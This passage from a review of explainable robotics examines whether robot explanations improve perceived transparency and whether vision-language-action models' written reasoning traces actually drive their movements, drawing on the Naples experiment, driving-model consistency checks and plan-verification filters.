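The three questions in the Naples experiment may likewise have measured one general impression. The researchers used a statistical model to combine them into a single transparency score, and the weights were fairly similar, at 0.385 for legibility, 0.352 for predictability and 0.299 for expectability. The weights add up to slightly more than 1, which raises every score by the same proportion and so doesn't affect the comparisons. On the combined score, people rated the version with both explanations and preferences above explanations only (p < .001), plain learning (p = .002) and preferences only (p = .036). They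 also rated preferences only above explanations only (p = .030), but this difference again fails the corrected threshold.

Participants also rated how safe and comfortable they would feel with the robot in future and how reliable they would consider it. For safety, the combination scored higher than all three other versions, and each difference remains significant after Bonferroni correction. For comfort, it scored clearly higher than plain learning and explanations only, but its advantage over preferences only (p = .039) would not remain significant after correction. For reliability, the only reported difference was between the combination and plain learning (p = .020), and it would not remain significant either.

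Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that greater transparency leads people to see the robot as safer, more comfortable and more reliable. The experiment can't establish that transparency was the cause. People may simply have liked a robot that did what they asked and talked to them about it, and so rated it higher on every question.

### Explaining while ignoring a request

Participants had to state a preference even when the robot was going to ignore it. The researchers did this to keep the procedure the same for all four versions, but it meant that the explanations-only robot asked people what they wanted, did something else and then explained why. The explanations may have drawn attention to the disregarded request.

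Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly think that participants may have felt disconnected from the explanations-only robot or ignored by it, while the silent robot in plain learning may have set more consistent expectations. Their best evidence is that participants rated the explanations-only robot significantly less sociable than every other version (p < .001 for each comparison), including plain learning, which also ignored their preferences. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest that the explanations made the robot seem more autonomous, which would have made its failure to respond look worse. This has less support, because they report no significant difference in rated agency between the two robots that ignored preferences.

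The order of the versions could have made the problem worse. Someone who had just watched a robot follow their preference and explain its decisions would be more likely to notice when the next robot did not. Random ordering stops this from always affecting the same version but doesn't remove the effect.

Research on robots that depart from a plan gives some reason to doubt that the explanations themselves annoyed people. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, had 82 people take part in a virtual military mission with a robot. In training, participants learned how the team was supposed to reach its goal, but in the mission the robot left the planned path. Trust fell when the robot did not explain why, and stayed stable when it did. If drawing attention to unexpected behaviour were harmful in itself, the explanation should have lowered trust further.

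However, the mission involved a planned path rather than a personal preference, and the robot could give a reason that served the goal it shared with its human partner. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment that is closer to the Naples case. A human or robot partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only their ratings of its ability. An explanation can thus convince people that a robot is competent but leave them thinking that it doesn't have their interests at heart, which would fit the low sociability ratings in Naples.

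It probably also matters whether the explanation deals with the request. In Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, 162 people read stories about a household robot that couldn't do exactly what it had been told, such as putting the groceries on a kitchen counter that someone was painting. In one version, the robot did nothing and gave no reason, and a participant commented that this "makes the user feel disregarded". In the others, it did the next best thing and gave an explanation:

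| What the robot explained | Responses that called the explanation helpful |
|---|---|
| The type of conflict | 58.0% |
| The reason for the conflict | 83.3% |
| The reason for the conflict and for its alternative | 93.2% |

Participants also trusted the robot more and were more satisfied with it when it gave reasons than when it only named the type of conflict. The explanations-only robot in Naples had no comparable reason to give, because nothing prevented it from keeping to the north and its program left that preference out.

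Psychologists who study fairness use the word "voice" for people's sense that those in charge have taken their views into account. According to *Feeling heard*, people can have this sense without believing that they influenced the decision. If this applies to robots, a robot that told people it had considered the northern route but found it longer might get much better ratings than the explanations-only robot, even if both took the same path.

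Plain learning may also be a misleading baseline. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people received buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content. The buttons did not actually regulate it, but people felt more in control and trusted the system more. Participants in Naples who stated a preference and heard nothing more about it could also have assumed that the robot was taking it into account, and so rated the plain version more highly. Explanations might then have improved their understanding but dispelled the illusion, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

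To remove the confound, researchers could add two versions in which nobody states a preference, one with explanations and one without. The picture-story experiment comes closest. Its participants had made no request for the robot to ignore, and explanations on their own raised their ratings of transparency. But it had more than ten times as many people and used pictures instead of a learning robot, so the ignored preferences may not explain why the results differed. The 2023 paper rightly concludes only that simple explanations alone might not make a robot more transparent to people whose preferences it ignores.

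### Predicting a robot that does what it is told

Following a person's preference could make a robot easier for them to predict even if they understand little about its policy. Someone who has asked the robot to keep to the north can predict that it will turn north at the next obstacle without knowing anything about rewards or Q-values, because they chose that part of the policy themselves.

This would make the robot more predictable to the person who stated the preference, but not to a visitor who doesn't know about it, and only for choices that the preference covers. Even that person would predict wrongly in some cases where the robot has learned something they don't know. In the example above, a person who always predicts "up" is right as long as the Q-values for up and down are equal, but wrong once the value for up drops to −7. An explanation at that moment could teach them when the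 robot makes an exception.

However, people didn't rate the preferences-only robot as significantly more predictable than the one using plain learning, as they should have if obedience were enough by itself. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, or perhaps people couldn't tell whether the robot was obeying. A robot that is still learning makes many odd moves, and one that ignores the preference will sometimes go the preferred way by chance. People may have needed the explanations mainly to confirm that the robot was following their request. If so, a short acknowledgement such as "keeping north, as you asked" might work as well as an explanation that contrasts two actions.

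A prediction test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could stop the robot at an obstacle in a new layout and ask participants which way it will go. Some participants would watch a robot that follows their own preference, and others would watch one that follows an earlier participant's preference, which they don't know beforehand. Within each group, the robot would tell some people nothing, tell others which preference it is following, and give the rest a full explanation. If obedience itself makes the robot predictable, participants whose own preference it follows should predict it well even when it tells them nothing. If people mainly need confirmation, being told the preference should help them as much as the full explanation does. If the reasons matter, people who receive the full explanation should predict best in layouts where the preferred route is longer and the robot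 abandons it.

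## Tests of whether a robot's stated reasoning drives its actions

The robot in Naples learned a table of estimates for one small grid, and a separate routine produced its explanations by comparing two actions. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models write a reasoning trace before the robot moves. Because the same network writes the trace first and then produces the movements, the trace seems to avoid both the limits on explaining a policy after training and the errors of a decision tree that only imitates the policy. This is an advantage only if the trace affects what the robot does next.

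### From images to movement

Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from many pictures and texts to describe images and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks. Each recording pairs camera and joint-sensor readings with the movement that followed, and training makes the model more likely to produce that movement from those readings. The result is a policy learned mainly by imitation instead of trial and error.

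Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, explain where the trace enters. Their simulated robot arm works in a loop:

1. The model receives the images, the state of the arm, the instruction and its own latest plan.
2. It produces one of two markers, which determines whether text or movement comes next.
3. After the text marker, it writes out the steps of the task, the steps it has completed and the next one, such as picking up a can of soup.
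4. After the movement marker, another part of the network, the action head, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of arm movements.
5. The arm keeps moving until the model produces the text marker again and updates its plan.

Write o for what the robot observes, z for the trace and a for the movement. The model's probabilities are then

P(z, a | o) = P(z | o) · P(a | z, o)

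The last term contains both z and o, so the movement can depend on the text, but it can also depend directly on the images. This design therefore doesn't force the robot to use what it has written.

The training text doesn't guarantee a connection between reasoning and action either. Robot recordings seldom come with reasons, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, watch each one and write a plan for it, which they checked by hand. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did much the same for driving. They showed Gemini the road and the path the car took over the next six seconds, and told it to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning that path. Models trained on this text therefore learn to write plausible reasons for movements that someone else chose.

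### Developers' claims about transparency

Google DeepMind released a model of this kind, Gemini Robotics 1.5, in September 2025. Parada (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, that it could explain its thinking in natural language, "making its decisions more transparent". When sorting laundry by colour, for instance, the model works out that white clothes go in the white bin, then that it should pick up the red sweater, then how to move the sweater closer. The technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), adds that people can use the reasoning traces to "predict its next steps". Its evidence for this is qualitative, which is weaker than a scored prediction test.

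The team did measure whether the traces help the robot, and the same model made considerably more progress on long tasks with its reasoning switched on than with it off. The text therefore evidently affects the movements. But text can help by breaking a hard instruction into easy ones, even if the reasons it contains did not determine the robot's choice.

Google DeepMind's descriptions of its later models put less weight on transparency. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new model enables robots to "reason through every movement", but did not claim that this makes them more transparent. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics*, did say that version 2 "can explain its approach while performing an action". The short page for the newest model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, mentions thinking and reasoning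 but neither transparency nor explanation. The change in emphasis may only reflect what the company wanted to advertise.

In these systems, the model that talks to people may not be the one that moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that chats with users and passes movement to a separate vision-language-action model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the same division in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where the planner tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid robot's arms and hands. The planner could accurately explain why it called for a metal bracket, but its explanation of why the hand reached for one bracket rather than the one beside it might be a guess.

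### Taking away the fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with a car that comes to a fallen tree. The model's reasoning trace describes the tree, a clear lane next to it and a dashed line that the car may cross. The trace gives the tree as the reason for changing lanes, and the car changes lanes. To test whether the tree was the reason, a researcher can edit it out of the image and run the model again. If it was, the car should now go straight on.

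The output of such models varies, so one run isn't enough. Suppose the car changes lane in 96 of 100 runs with the tree. If it does so in only 3 of 100 without the tree, the tree caused nearly all of the lane changes. If it still does so in 90, something else in the picture is enough to trigger them, such as a car ahead that is already pulling out. Editing the picture might itself disturb the network, so a careful tester would also remove something irrelevant, such as a roadside bush, and check that the car still changes lane.

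This test is close to what a bystander needs. Someone who trusts the trace will predict that the car stays in its lane when the road is clear.

Passing the test wouldn't show that the text affected the steering, though, because the network could respond to the tree separately when it writes and when it steers. The tester can check by leaving the tree in the picture and replacing the words "change lane" with "keep lane". If the car still changes lane, it is steering by the picture. Foutter and colleagues call a trace mechanistically faithful only if such edits carry through to the movement and the image cannot restore the original action. They consider this impractical to use directly as a training goal, so they developed a substitute.

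### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves what the robot does, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it chose its actions. They first examined whether a model's driving and the quality of its reasoning traces improve together, using Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from Nvidia. The newsletter *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* describes these models as showing their logical process.

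The researchers compared a version trained only on annotated examples with one that was then trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator read both versions' reasoning traces and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each predicted path was from the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

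The extra training improved sideways accuracy most reliably when the reasoning trace improved too. But sideways accuracy also often improved when neither trace fitted the scene, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the older trace. When the two traces were of similar quality, accuracy along the road, which depends on speed and braking, improved about equally whether or not they fitted the scene.

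If the path improves but the trace stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the trace is unfaithful. "Slow down for the car ahead" can still be a true account after the model learns to brake at a better moment. The scenes where the path improved and the trace got worse are more suspicious, but with 200 scenes split into six categories, there can't be many in each. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and performance inconclusive, which seems right.

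### Five consistency checks

They check whether the parts of a trace are consistent with each other, as a substitute for the editing test. Each trace has a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision picked from fixed lists, such as "yield" or "lane change left". The model then produces a path of 24 points covering six seconds.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The description fits the image | The trace describes a fallen tree, but the road is clear |
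| The justification follows from the description | The description mentions a tree, but the justification is a red light |
| The decision follows from the justification | The car needs to go round the tree, but the decision is to keep lane |
| The path carries out the decision | The decision is to change lane, but the path goes straight on |
| The path carries out the justification | The justification is to slow down and go round the tree, but the car speeds up as it changes lane |

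The last check is useful because a decision label is so brief that a path can match it and still contradict the stated reason. A trace is consistent only if it passes all five checks.

Foutter and colleagues prove that passing these checks is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. If each part is derived only from the part before it, and follows sensibly from it, then every pair must fit together. Passing them isn't sufficient, because a network could steer directly from the image and also write a sensible account of the same image. Such a trace would pass every check even though the account had no effect on the steering.

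The proof also assumes that the network perceives the road correctly. If the network mistakes a shadow for a tree, writes that a tree is blocking the lane, and swerves for that reason, its trace fails the first check even though it gives the real reason. That trace would be more useful to an engineer than one that correctly reported a clear road. The checks therefore measure a mixture of faithfulness and accuracy.

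### Training a car to match its words

To apply the checks on a large scale, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 40,000 examples. Four people also graded 100 of them, and Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. A smaller model called Pinocchio learned to reproduce Gemini's grades. The researchers then trained a driving model with a reward made up mainly of

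−(path error) + log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₅

where each p is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that the trace passes that check. A check with p = 0.9 costs the model only 0.1, while one with p = 0.1 costs 2.3, so it gains most by removing clear contradictions.

They trained the model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Reward used in further training | Path error | Traces that passed all five checks |
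|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with a reference trace | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's checks raised consistency by 4 percentage points over the reward for matching a reference trace and by 18 points over the reward for an accurate path, but path error was about 4 per cent higher than with the path reward alone. The advantage came from the two checks that compare the path with the words. The reference-trace reward did better on the two checks that concern the scene description.

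The path reward alone raised consistency from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent, so driving and reasoning are less separate than the comparison of 200 scenes might suggest. A model that drives sensibly will more often do what a sensible justification calls for, even if the justification didn't influence its driving.

The researchers trained another version with a reward that depended on what happened when they swapped in stored reasoning, which is closer to the editing test. Only 43.9 per cent of its traces passed, about the same as with the path reward. That result can't show whether this version relied on its text more than the others did, because a model can follow its text closely and still describe the road badly.

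Gemini wrote the original traces, supplied the grades that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce traces that Gemini grades highly, but this is unlikely to explain all of it because Gemini's grades agreed with those of human graders. After training, nearly two in five traces still failed at least one check.

Foutter and colleagues also tested how the models respond to altered scenes. They used Gemini to add new hazards to 66 images, including fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists, and to judge the models' responses. Unlike in the tree example, they did not remove objects that a trace had named.

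| Model | Trace responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match a reference trace | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper reports that training with Pinocchio made the model 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo (7.6 against 4.6). The difference is five scenes against three, which could easily be due to chance.

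The path of the model trained with Pinocchio responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but in 16 of these the trace did not properly account for the response. If the trace and path had reacted independently of each other, both would have reacted in about four scenes by chance (12 × 21 / 66 ≈ 3.8), and they did so in five. This is what we would expect if the model's reactions to hazards mostly did not depend on the text. The counts are too small to confirm this, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a rough indication because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

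In one of these scenes, with a cyclist painted into the road, the model trained for an accurate path generated a trace in which it should slow down, but a path in which it sped up. Alpamayo generated a trace in which it would yield, but a path in which it steered without braking. No car drove these predicted paths, but if one had, a pedestrian who relied on either trace could have been badly hurt.

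### Written plans and their outcomes

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the robot's movements bring about what its plan describes. A robot that plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese is unfaithful in this sense. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct in one of their tests, and most failures came from the movements.

To measure the gap, they show a vision-language model, GPT-4o, an image from the start of the task, a predicted image of the outcome and the written plan. It answers 1 if the outcome fulfils the plan and 0 if not. Their program uses this test before the arm moves:

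1. It generates ten different movement sequences for the same plan.
2. It runs each one in a simulator to predict the outcome.
3. GPT-4o compares each outcome with the plan.
4. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

If each sequence has an independent probability p of carrying out the plan, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For p = 0.2 this is 89 per cent, so a robot that usually fails to do what it has written can become fairly dependable. Checking can't help if the model never produces the right movement.

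With this filter, the arm succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat the earlier methods by up to 15 per cent. Its success rate fell to 45 per cent when the researchers changed the background and camera angle, though this was still the best of the four methods compared. These figures measure completed tasks, so they show only indirectly how often the outcome matched the plan. The experiments were also run entirely in simulation, where the program could try out each movement in a copy of the same simulated world. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either could let bad movements past the filter.

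Both remedies change the robot's behaviour to match what it says, whereas a program that explains a policy through a decision tree bases the explanation on the behaviour. Wu and colleagues' filter is similar to the preference shield in Naples, but uses the robot's own plan instead of a person's request.

For someone standing next to the arm, a match between its stated plan and its actions may be the more useful kind. If they read "pick up the soup" and the arm takes the cream cheese, their prediction is wrong whether the arm was clumsy or was pursuing another goal. But making actions match the plan doesn't make the stated reasons true. A car could change lane every time it writes that it will, and always give an obstacle as the reason, but still change lane when there is no obstacle.

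### What a reader of the traces could predict

Neither Foutter and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured whether reading the traces helps people predict the robot's actions. The driving results allow a rough estimate for a reader who always believes the stated decision. In the German scenes, the path of the model trained with Pinocchio carried out that decision 82.5 per cent of the time, so such a reader would be right about that often.

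On ordinary roads, someone who always predicted that the car would stay in its lane might do nearly as well as someone who read the trace. The trace would be most useful when something unusual happens, but judging by the painted hazards, that is also when it is least dependable.

Predicting a robot's action is also easy right after reading its trace, like repeating the announcement "turning left" in Cohen and colleagues' videos. Edmonds and colleagues set a harder test by removing the medicine-bottle robot's live plan before asking people to predict its actions. Traces could be tested the same way, using new scenes such as the road without the tree. A comparison group should read equally plausible traces that another language model has made up from the same videos. If the made-up traces help just as much, the benefit comes from readers' common sense about driving, not from anything the traces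 reveal about the robot.

People would also have to read the traces in time. For the single step of picking up a tennis ball, one trace from Gemini Robotics 1.5 lists the left arm's direction of movement, the type of grasp and the rotation of both wrists, and each step lasts only a few seconds. An engineer looking for a fault might want all of this, but a person reaching for something on the same table probably needs only the words "pick up the yellow tennis ball".
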